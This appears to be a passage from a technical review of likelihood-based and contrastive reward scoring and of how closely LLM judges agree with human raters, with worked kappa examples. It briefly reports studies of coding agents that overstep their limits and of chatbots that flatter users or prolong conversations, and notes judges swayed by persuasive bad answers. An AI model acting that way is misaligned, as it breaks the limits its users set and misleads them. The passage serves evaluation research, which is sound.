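A token's probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and adding a token cannot raise an answer's total log-probability. If every token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 20 tokens scores −13.9 and an answer of 60 tokens scores −41.6, regardless of content. The usual correction is to divide the total by the number of tokens. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) gives both formulas, with the sum for whole sentences and the average for models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems.

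The direction of the length bias depends on the task. *ContrastScore* (Wang, Larionov and colleagues, 2025) measured the correlation between likelihood scores and length for six models. On translations, it ranged from −0.46 to −0.69, so shorter translations tended to score higher. On summaries, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.41, so longer summaries tended to score higher, possibly because they copy more from the article and copied text is easy to predict.

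Likelihood also penalises a correct but unusual word. In one example, a Chinese sentence asks where to find a product's anti-counterfeiting mark. Two English translations are identical except for the last word, which is "logo" in one and "product" in the other. Human raters preferred the "logo" translation. The scoring model, Qwen 3B, gave "product" a probability of 0.0028 and "logo" 0.0005, so the worse translation got the higher score. An evaluator can't tell from the probability alone whether an improbable word is wrong or just rare.

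### Scoring the answer under two prompts

Contrastive scoring tries to remove this effect by comparing the answer's probability under the positive prompt z⁺ and the negative prompt z⁻:

R(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, z⁺) − log π₀(y | x, z⁻)

A rare word is usually rare after both prompts, so most of its penalty cancels. What remains is the difference that the prompts make. Suppose a model assigns these log-probabilities to two answers to the same question:

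| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after the positive prompt | −40 | −90 |
| Log-probability after the negative prompt | −41 | −96 |
| Contrastive score R | 1 | 6 |
| Length in tokens | 20 | 60 |
| Positive log-probability per token | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Contrastive score per token | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Plain likelihood puts A far ahead, at −40 against −90. Contrastive scoring puts B ahead, because B is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as probable after the positive prompt as after the negative one, while A is only e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Dividing the likelihood scores by length also puts B ahead, so A led only because it was shorter. B still leads when the contrastive scores are divided by length, but its score falls from six times A's to twice A's. If B had needed 150 tokens to reach its contrastive score of 6, it would have scored 0.04 per token and ranked below A.

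Contrastive scoring also has a length problem. If each token adds 0.05, the summed score is 1 after 20 tokens and 10 after 200, so summing favours a long, mildly good answer over a short, very good one. Averaging has the opposite weakness, because neutral detail after a decisive sentence lowers the score. Neither method is right in general, and without human ratings the evaluator has little basis for choosing between them.

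### The implicit reward

The same formula follows from the theory of training with rewards. When developers train a model π against a reward model, they usually want high rewards without moving too far from the starting model π₀. They therefore maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over the model's own outputs, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀ and is 0 if it hasn't moved. The constant β sets the price of moving. Cai and colleagues give the solution:

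π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at 0, when π equals π\*. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives the *implicit reward*, the reward that would have made π\* the best model to train:

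r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

For a small check, suppose there are two possible answers with a probability of 0.5 each, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1. Then Z is 1.86, and the trained model gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The log-ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. They differ by 1, as the rewards do, and adding log Z = 0.62 to each recovers the rewards.

To get contrastive scoring, we treat the model with the positive prompt as π\* and the model with the negative prompt as the starting model:

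r(x, y) = β · R(x, y) + β log Z(x)

Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a question, R ranks those answers as r does. Average R also works for comparing two models that answered the same questions, because both averages leave out the same Z terms. A single pass mark for all questions is unreliable, because Z varies from question to question and a score of 5 could be good on one and poor on another.

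Nobody trained the prompted model on this reward. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that we can "pretend" that one model came from the other by such training. The algebra works for almost any two models, including two that differ only in politeness, so it can't show that the implicit reward measures quality. To treat the reward as a measure of quality, the evaluator has to assume that switching prompts changes the model's outputs exactly as training for the intended quality would. If the positive prompt also makes the model more formal, R also rewards formality.

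### Rewards in a model's own logits

More recent work does without the second prompt. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 proof that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model. The reward comes from the model's *logits*, the raw numbers that it converts into probabilities. *LC-ERD* (2026) presents a proof of the same claim and uses it as the basis of a method for training reasoning models.

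The argument treats writing as a series of decisions, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. It then asks which rewards would explain the choices of the people who wrote the training text. Let f(s, a) be the logit for token a after text s, and let V(s) = log Σₐ exp f(s, a), the term that turns logits into log-probabilities. The proof identifies f with the total reward that a good writer could expect after choosing a. The reward for a single token is then its logit minus the value of the text that results:

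r(sₜ, yₜ) = f(sₜ, yₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) = log π₀(yₜ | sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)

When we add this up over a whole answer, all the V terms cancel except the first and last. If the value is 0 once the text is finished, the total is log π₀(y|x) + V(x). V(x) is the same for all answers to a question, so this reward ranks complete answers the same way plain likelihood does, with the same bias towards short, ordinary text. The rewards for single tokens may still be useful in training, where it helps to know which step of an answer went wrong. According to the survey, another method, DICE, adds a length penalty to the implicit reward.

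The proof also assumes that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations by experts, which is hard to accept for internet text. *LC-ERD* interprets the result as a reward for the logical consistency of the data, but nothing in the derivation is specific to logic. A popular misconception could also receive a high reward, because it is easy to predict.

### Other models' answers

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive scoring most directly in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, where they aimed to train Llama 2 models to be less harmful without human labels. The model answered each question twice, once as a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and once as an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". It then computed R for both answers, and the difference determined how strongly the training favoured the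 first. GPT-4 judged that the resulting 7B model won 45% of comparisons with a model trained on human preferences by a similar method, and lost 34%.

The researchers also checked how often the sign of the difference in R matched human preferences, and how often a judge's direct choice of the better answer did. They used pairs of answers that Llama 2 had generated with the two prompts, 1,000 of which people labelled, and pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, an existing safety dataset.

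| Scorer | Agreement on self-generated pairs | Agreement on existing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, contrastive scoring | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, contrastive scoring | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, written choice | 56.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama-2-13B, written choice | 60.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama-2-70B, written choice | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4, written choice | 87.4% | 85.2% |

A 7B model's probabilities were a much better guide than a 70B model's written choice on the self-generated pairs, but barely better than chance on the existing pairs. Liu, Bai and colleagues explain that answers from one model are alike in most respects, so the prompts mainly pick up the difference in harmfulness, while the answers in the existing pairs also differ in many other ways.

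Even the 79.4% probably overstates what the score adds. Most differences in R were positive for these pairs, so the score usually picked the answer from the positive prompt. Always picking that answer, without using the score, might have worked nearly as well. But the score does carry some information. When both answers came from the same ordinary prompt, GPT-4 was more likely to agree with the score when the difference in R was large.

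This is a serious limitation for evaluation, which usually means comparing answers from several models. It matters less to a developer comparing two drafts from one model. The evaluator also needs the scoring model's probabilities for text that the scoring model didn't write. These are easy to get from a model with downloadable weights, but many commercial services don't provide them.

Wang, Larionov and colleagues tested a similar contrast for evaluation, using a larger and a smaller model instead of two prompts. On news summaries, the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.40 to 0.43 for Llama models, while a single Llama model's likelihood reached about 0.46. The log-ratio does worse partly because it is 0 whether both models give a token a probability of 0.9 or both give it 0.1, so it doesn't reflect how surprising the token is. It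 also becomes unstable when the denominator is close to 0. Contrastive scoring with two prompts uses the same kind of ratio and presumably has the same weaknesses, although they did not test this.

Their own formula replaces the ratio with a difference. It adds up log |p − 0.1q| over the tokens, where p is the larger model's probability and q the smaller one's. This raised the correlation for Llama models to between 0.47 and 0.50. With a weight of only 0.1 on the smaller model, the score stays close to plain likelihood. The researchers chose that weight because it worked best on Chinese-to-English translations with human scores, so the method isn't entirely free of human labels.

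### Training a scorer on constructed pairs

In contrastive prompting, developers generate pairs of answers with the two prompts and label each answer by the prompt that produced it. They then train a reward model on the pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss used for human labels. The reward model can then score answers from any source.

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) introduced the method and used it to train LLaMA-7B, an early open model that hadn't been trained as an assistant. They started from about 40,000 conversations for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines. The two prompts could differ by as little as one word in brackets before the model's reply, such as "harmless" or "harmful". They wanted the prompts to look as similar as possible while producing a large difference in the intended quality, because the reward model will also learn any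 other difference between the two sets of answers.

They compared this with the more common approach of generating two answers from one prompt and having the model choose the better one. When LLaMA-7B produced the data, GPT-4 preferred the results of contrastive prompting in 84.8% of comparisons for harmlessness, and human raters also preferred them overall. They also tested the reward models from both approaches on 2,000 human-labeled pairs.

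| Source of the training labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, contrastive prompting | 52.4% | 64.4% |
| LLaMA-7B, model's choice | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-30B, contrastive prompting | 55.9% | 66.7% |
| LLaMA-30B, model's choice | 45.7% | 66.2% |

A scorer that was right 52.4% of the time trained a clearly less harmful chatbot, although it would be useless for deciding which of two chatbots is less harmful. Training uses many scores, so a weak tendency in the right direction can be enough, whereas evaluation relies on the verdicts themselves. Good training results are therefore weak evidence that a scorer is fit for evaluation. The training pairs may partly explain the low accuracy, because opposed prompts produce very different answers, which makes the labels more reliable but leaves the scorer few close cases to learn from.

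The advantage of labelling responses by the prompts that produced them, rather than asking the model to judge them, also shrank as the model improved. Yang and colleagues generated pairs with opposed prompts and then had the model relabel them. With LLaMA-7B, the original labels led to better results in at least 86% of GPT-4's comparisons on the main measure of each task. With LLaMA-30B, that fell to 54.6% for harmlessness, and relabelling led to better results for helpfulness and story outlines. Current judges are far more capable than LLaMA-30B, so the case for using the prompts to label pairs instead of a judge is probably weaker now.

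The self-taught judge of Wang, Kulikov and colleagues also learned from constructed pairs, although it writes its verdicts. Its poor answers were responses to an altered instruction, which avoided the obvious signs of deliberately bad writing, but the gains were uneven. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, accuracy rose from 58.9% to 84.2%, but on the easy ones it fell from 97.6% to 96.6%. On MT-Bench, agreement with human raters rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. Learning to notice when an answer misses the instruction doesn't necessarily make a judge better at choosing between two answers that both follow it.

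The source of the pairs also affected what the judge learned. In a separate comparison after one round of training, pairs of right and wrong solutions to maths problems raised accuracy on reasoning from 78.5% to 83.0% but did not change accuracy on difficult chat questions. Pairs from altered instructions raised accuracy on those chat questions to 70.6%.

### Two scorers with the same benchmark result

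*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) applied constructed pairs to models that process images. The researchers took captions from the web and used a program to change a detail, turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They ran a Qwen3-VL model on the image with each caption and trained a small scorer on the model's internal activations to score the original caption higher. The Qwen model didn't change, and the smallest version of the scorer had 2,048 parameters. The training used no human preferences, but the researchers did use a labelled benchmark to choose which layer's activations to use.

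With the largest Qwen model, the scorer was right on 72.4% of VL-RewardBench, a test with human preference labels, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. With the three smaller Qwen models, the trained scorers were right on 66.9% to 68.2%, compared with 52.5% to 56.9% for plain likelihood.

Li, Fan and colleagues then trained two scorers on different parts of the same data. One learned from changes that CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, could easily detect, and the other from changes it could hardly detect. Their accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was almost the same, at 59.7% and 60.3%, which hid differences that appeared on VL-RewardBench. There, the second scorer did better on questions about hallucination, where the worse answer describes something that isn't in the image (78.4% against 72.0%), but worse on reasoning questions (56.8% against 63.4%).

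Carelessly chosen pairs can push accuracy well below chance. When the researchers used human captions as the better answers and a model's captions as the worse ones, accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench fell to 36%. The two sets differed in author, length and style as well as in correctness, and the scorer learned those differences. Even with the carefully edited captions, length distorted the results on one group of safety questions, where a scorer built on the 2B model got 99.8% right and one built on the 8B model got 19%.

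The researchers also had scorers pick the best of 16 answers from a single model, which is closer to practical use. Benchmark accuracy didn't predict which scorer would choose well. On one set of hard questions, the model's most common answer was wrong 32% of the time. Compared with choosing the most common answer, choosing by plain likelihood did 9.2 points better on that set and the best trained scorer did 10.8 points better, but the difference between those two could be chance. Likelihood may have done so much better here than on the benchmarks because all the candidates came from one model, which would fit what Liu, Bai and colleagues found for contrastive scores.

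Another scorer learned from the model's own answers, which a program had labelled correct or incorrect. It reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, whereas the scorers trained on edited captions did not reduce it. But its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, lower than theirs.

On MMRB2, a third benchmark, the trained scorer was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the same Qwen model writing out its verdicts. The scorer uses much less compute because it needs only one pass per answer and generates no text, whereas written judging requires a verdict for each order of the two answers.

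## How closely do prompted judges agree with human raters?

Many of the accuracy figures so far measure how often a scorer's verdicts match human labels. A figure such as 80% is hard to interpret by itself. It may be little better than always guessing the more common verdict if that verdict is much more common than the other, or as good as any person could manage if people often disagree about the task. Researchers use several measures to account for this, and the choice of measure can change how good a judge looks.

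### Measuring agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose a judge and a person each mark 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Person passes | Person fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, but two raters who handed out passes at random at these rates would also agree quite often. Both would pass 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of the answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%, so chance alone produces 62% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* is the share of the remaining 38% that the raters achieved:

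κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", but these labels don't show whether a judge is good enough for a particular job.

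Kappa can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose a judge and a person each check 100 runs of a coding agent for rule violations, and each flags two runs, but not the same two. They agree on 96% of the runs, but chance alone would produce 96.08% agreement, so kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports this pattern for real judges. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and about 0 on two others. The study attributes such low values to the rarity of violations, which is arithmetically correct. But the judge in the example missed both violations that the person found, so for anyone who wants to find violations, the 96% agreement is more misleading than the low kappa.

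*Krippendorff's alpha* is based on disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with more than two raters and with ordered scales, where it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. With two raters and unordered labels, it is nearly the same as kappa.

Researchers often compare scores using a rank correlation such as Spearman's. Because it depends only on the order of the answers, it doesn't show whether two raters use the scale the same way. A judge that marks every exam three points too low has a perfect rank correlation with the examiners, yet it fails students who should pass. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore also reports the average difference in points and the kappa for pass/fail decisions.

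### The 2023 result for GPT-4

The best-known evidence that a prompted judge can stand in for people comes from MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models, and had GPT-4 compare the same answers. These are the results for the first question of each conversation:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 85% | 66% |
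| Two human raters | 81% | 63% |
| Two random raters | 50% | 33% |

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" concludes that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other. The figures were similar on the follow-up questions, except that people agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%) when ties were counted.

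The 85% agreement rate excludes every comparison in which the person or GPT-4 declared a tie, or in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed. This left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons.

Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues compared three judges with about 3,000 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time, Claude 53% and GPT-3.5 54%. Claude and GPT-3.5 gave a consistent preference much less often than GPT-4, and the figures without ties leave out the cases where they didn't.

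### Twenty-one judges in 2026

The broadest recent test is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human preferences, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, on subjects such as maths and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. The table gives kappa for eight of the judges, with their rank among the 21 in brackets.

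| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 0.879 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
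| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

All 21 judges score between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, but between 0.271 and 0.875 on JudgeBench. Their ranking also changes, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from fifth to twentieth and MiniMax M2.7 rising from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven judges move at least four places between two of the benchmarks.

Part of this reshuffling is noise in the MT-Bench ranking. The fifth and seventeenth judges differ by only 0.035 in kappa, and the sampling error of a single kappa from 2,391 comparisons is roughly ±0.03. A judge's place in that ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose it. The differences between judges on JudgeBench are much larger than the sampling error, even with only 350 pairs.

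The benchmarks also measure different abilities. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 came out over nearly two years, and their kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but hardly changed on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). A model that gets better at maths can spot more wrong solutions, but this doesn't help it predict which of two acceptable blog posts a graduate student preferred. There may also be little room for improvement on MT-Bench. If the three verdicts are about equally common, the 63% agreement between two human raters corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, roughly what most of these judges score.

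Norman and colleagues turned off or minimized the judges' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison fair and the output short. The same models might do better with reasoning, most likely on JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is right.

### Does chance explain the gap between agreement and kappa?

On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across the 21 judges, raw agreement exceeds kappa by an average of 38.6 points. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which is supposedly common because MT-Bench has three balanced labels (A wins, B wins, tie).

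The numbers don't support this explanation. With three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, and 84.9% gives

κ = (0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

Chance-corrected agreement would be 0.70 with two equally common labels. A value of 0.511 would require 69% chance agreement, which with two labels means one of them makes up about 81% of all verdicts. The paper also claims that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but for two raters with the same label frequencies, chance agreement is lowest when all labels are equally common.

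More likely, the two figures cover different comparisons. Raw agreement, as the paper defines it, excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. If chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 means agreement on about 67% of all comparisons, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 when they counted ties. A judge that agrees with people on 84.9% of the decided comparisons would agree on about 67% overall if people called a fifth of all comparisons ties and the judge matched none of those.

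Two other results fit this account. For every judge, Krippendorff's alpha is lower than kappa on MT-Bench, by up to 0.02, but identical to three decimal places on RewardBench. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha falls below kappa when the raters use the labels in different proportions, as they would if people often declared ties and judges rarely did. On RewardBench, which has no ties, chance does explain most of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Given Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 95.6%, we would expect a kappa of 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898.

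When people preferred one of two MT-Bench answers, the best judges picked the same answer about 85% of the time. A kappa near 0.5 doesn't mean that this agreement is mostly luck, because the judges' weakness is recognising when people had no preference. This does little harm to a win rate computed from many comparisons, provided that the judge splits those cases evenly between the two models. It matters more if someone wants to know whether two versions of a product differ at all, because a judge that rarely declares a tie will report preferences that people don't have.

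### Agreement by task

MT-Bench and JudgeBench test judges on different tasks, and wider surveys show even larger differences. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) combined 20 existing datasets with human ratings, more than 70,000 items, into JUDGE-BENCH. They gave 11 models the human raters' instructions, where these were available. The table shows selected results for GPT-4o. For datasets with several raters per item, the last column gives the agreement between a single human rater and the combined human ratings.

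| What the judge rated | Measure | GPT-4o | Single human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, natural) | kappa | 0.84 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Replies in conversations (Topical Chat) | kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Generated recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation (WMT 2020) | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |

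GPT-4o's average kappa was 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the average is a poor guide to its agreement with people on any particular task. Disagreement among human raters doesn't fully explain the low values. The raters of Topical Chat agreed fairly well with each other, but GPT-4o hardly agreed with them at all. No model was the best judge on every task. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, had a correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings of news summaries, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o.

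Agreement was lowest on safety. Some models refused to rate these conversations or wrote explanations instead of verdicts, and the researchers replaced each invalid response with a random one. GPT-4o's kappa was −0.24, meaning it tended to give the opposite of the human verdict. The random replacements can't explain this, because they pull kappa towards 0.

Every model agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-generated text. This is worrying for evaluating language models, because evaluators usually have to judge machine-generated text. The cause is unclear, since the two kinds of text came from different datasets with different tasks.

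These models are now more than two years old, and recent ones do better on some comparable tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides whether a chatbot's reply breaks a specific rule, such as one against claiming to have hobbies or a body. On 90 replies, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with six human annotators, compared with 0.76 between pairs of annotators. A second study used 20 replies for each of nine rules, and the table gives kappa for four of the rules.

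| Rule against | Two people | Claude Opus 4.6 and a person | GPT-5.4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing personal information | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Expressing emotions | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Prolonging the conversation | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

With only 20 replies per rule, the individual rows are imprecise, but the pattern is plausible. A claim to have a body is explicit in the text, but recognising flattery requires deciding how much praise the user's message deserved. All three judges in the study were far below the human level on this.

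A similar spread appears in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply lacked a referral to help, but 0.34 on whether it embellished what the user had said. The vote did no better than the best single judge, Gemini, which had a kappa of 0.75.

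Prompted judges can agree closely with experts on technical material when they have a clear standard and the means to check it. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAN LLMs DISCOVER SCIENTIFIC LAWS IN REAL AND PARALLEL WORLDS?*, used GPT-5.4-mini to grade formulas that other models had proposed to fit scientific data. The judge could run code and had a list of requirements from the scientific literature, such as physical constraints on the formula. On 135 items, its agreement with the majority verdicts of five experts was 0.82 (kappa) for scientific validity and 0.84 (weighted kappa) for how much of a hidden formula the other model had recovered. Weighted kappa counts near misses as small disagreements. Both values were within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

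### Creative work and the comparison with an average rater

Agreement is much lower where quality is a matter of taste. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people worked with a chatbot to reproduce a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and make up funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the results, and three people scored 54 submissions per task using the same criteria. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-5's rank correlation with the mean human score was 0.301, and the correlation between two individual people was 0.298. The researchers concluded that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

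This comparison favours the judge because averaging three people's scores cancels some of their quirks, so anyone will agree better with the average than with one of the three. If all raters are equally good and their errors are independent, a fourth person's scores would have a correlation of about r·√(3/(1 + 2r)) with the average of the first three, where r is the correlation between two individuals. The third column of the table shows the result of this formula for the published figures.

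| Task | Two people | Fourth person and the average (expected) | GPT-5 and the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a picture | 0.387 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| Job application message | 0.280 | 0.39 | 0.171 |
| Funny phrases | 0.226 | 0.32 | 0.156 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as another person would have on the pictures, where there was a target to compare with, but only about half as well on the two writing tasks. Morabito and colleagues attribute the low values to the subjectivity of the tasks. Subjectivity would explain why people agree so little with each other, but a judge that shared the raters' tastes as much as another person does should still have matched the values in the third column. With 54 submissions per task, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.2 either way, so the shortfall isn't certain.

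*M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, compared the average score of three judges with the average score of three people on 300 items and found a correlation of 0.78, against about 0.71 between two individual people. By the same calculation as above, a fourth person's scores would have correlated with the three people's average at about 0.79, so the three judges together were worth roughly one more human rater. That is a good result, though slightly weaker than the comparison with 0.71 suggests. The average of a second group of three people would have reached about 0.88.

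### When disagreements all go one way

In medicine, published agreement is mostly high. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found ten studies that report kappa between judges and human experts, with values from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78. Researchers who find their judge works poorly may be less likely to use it and publish the result, so the typical judge could agree less with experts.

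*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found much lower agreement. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and asked four models to reply. A good reply would notice that information was missing or ask for it. Four judges and two independent clinicians then assessed 50 of the replies. The clinicians found 52% and 70% of them appropriate, while the judges accepted between 66% (Grok 4.3) and 84% (GPT-5.5). Afrasyab, who is a physician, also rated the replies, and the judges' kappa with the majority verdict of the three human raters was only 0.20 to 0.43.

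The direction of the errors is more informative here than kappa. GPT-5.5 accepted 16 replies that the majority rejected and rejected only one that the majority accepted. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The study is small, and the deletions were crude, often breaking off mid-word. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 different prompts could still be answered properly. Even so, an evaluator who relied on GPT-5.5 would have reported that 16% of these replies were overconfident, compared with 46% by majority verdict.

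### Single answers and model averages

Evaluators often want to know only which of two models is better, and a judge can get this right even if it misjudges many individual answers.

Suppose people would pass 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's. The judge is mediocre. It passes 80% of the answers that people would pass, and also 40% of those that people would fail. Its pass rates are then

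A: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 68%

B: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 64%

The judge agrees with people on only 73% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.4, but A still comes out ahead because the same errors affect both models and largely cancel out. The errors do shrink the gap from 10 points to 4, and a smaller gap takes more answers to detect. With 100 independent answers per model, the judge would put the models in the wrong order about 25% of the time, compared with about 3% of the time with 1,000.

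Real results show the same effect. In the second study by Huang, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than Claude Opus 4.6 did, with a kappa of 0.44 compared with 0.65. Yet the two models ranked all 26 chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. Both rankings could still differ from the one people would produce, because this correlation only compares the models with each other. The chatbots were also easy to tell apart, since their violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%.

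Agreement is lower on both levels when the models are similar in quality. Zheng and colleagues sorted their comparisons by the difference between the two models' win rates. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of the decided comparisons between the closest models and on nearly all of those between the most unequal ones. Overall agreement therefore depends on which models a benchmark includes. MT-Bench, for example, paired GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B. Verdicts on such pairs raise the average but don't help someone choose between two good models.

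The judge's errors also cancel only if it makes the same kinds of error for both models. Suppose model B's bad answers are unusually persuasive, and the judge passes 55% of them instead of 40%. B's pass rate is now 70%, ahead of A's 68%, although people still prefer A. The judge's agreement with people on B's answers has fallen only from 72% to 66%, which a small check would probably miss. More data would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. A judge can make this kind of error if it favours long answers or its own outputs.

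Even without such errors, judges' average scores don't always agree closely with people's. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had people and three judges rate the replies of 25 models for five personality traits, such as caution and boldness. The correlation between people's and judges' average scores for each model was 0.51 on average, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for caution.

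Much of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the human ratings. Each model's human average rested on a median of only 37 ratings, and raters often disagreed about the same reply. Contreras estimated that the reliability of these averages, meaning the correlation between two such sets, was 0.31 to 0.62. Dividing each correlation with the human averages by the square root of their reliability estimates what it would be without that noise. This gives between 0.78 and 0.95 for four of the traits, but only 0.45 for deference. With only 25 models, all of these estimates are rough, and the one for deference is compatible with no agreement.

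Agreement on averages is enough for choosing between models or checking whether a new version is better than the last. Agreement on individual answers is needed when a developer uses the judge to block unsafe replies, pick the best of several drafts, or find failures that a person should read. An estimate that a model fails in 5% of cases can be accurate even if the judge makes many errors on individual answers, as long as it wrongly passes about as many answers as it wrongly fails. Neither a high kappa nor a correct ranking guarantees that balance.

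## Which humans should a judge agree with, and what does agreement prove?

A judge is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. High agreement with human raters proves this only if the human ratings also measure that quality and the comparison between the judge and a person is fair. Researchers often treat high agreement as proof of validity, but either condition can fail while the agreement figure looks normal.

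### Experts and crowdworkers

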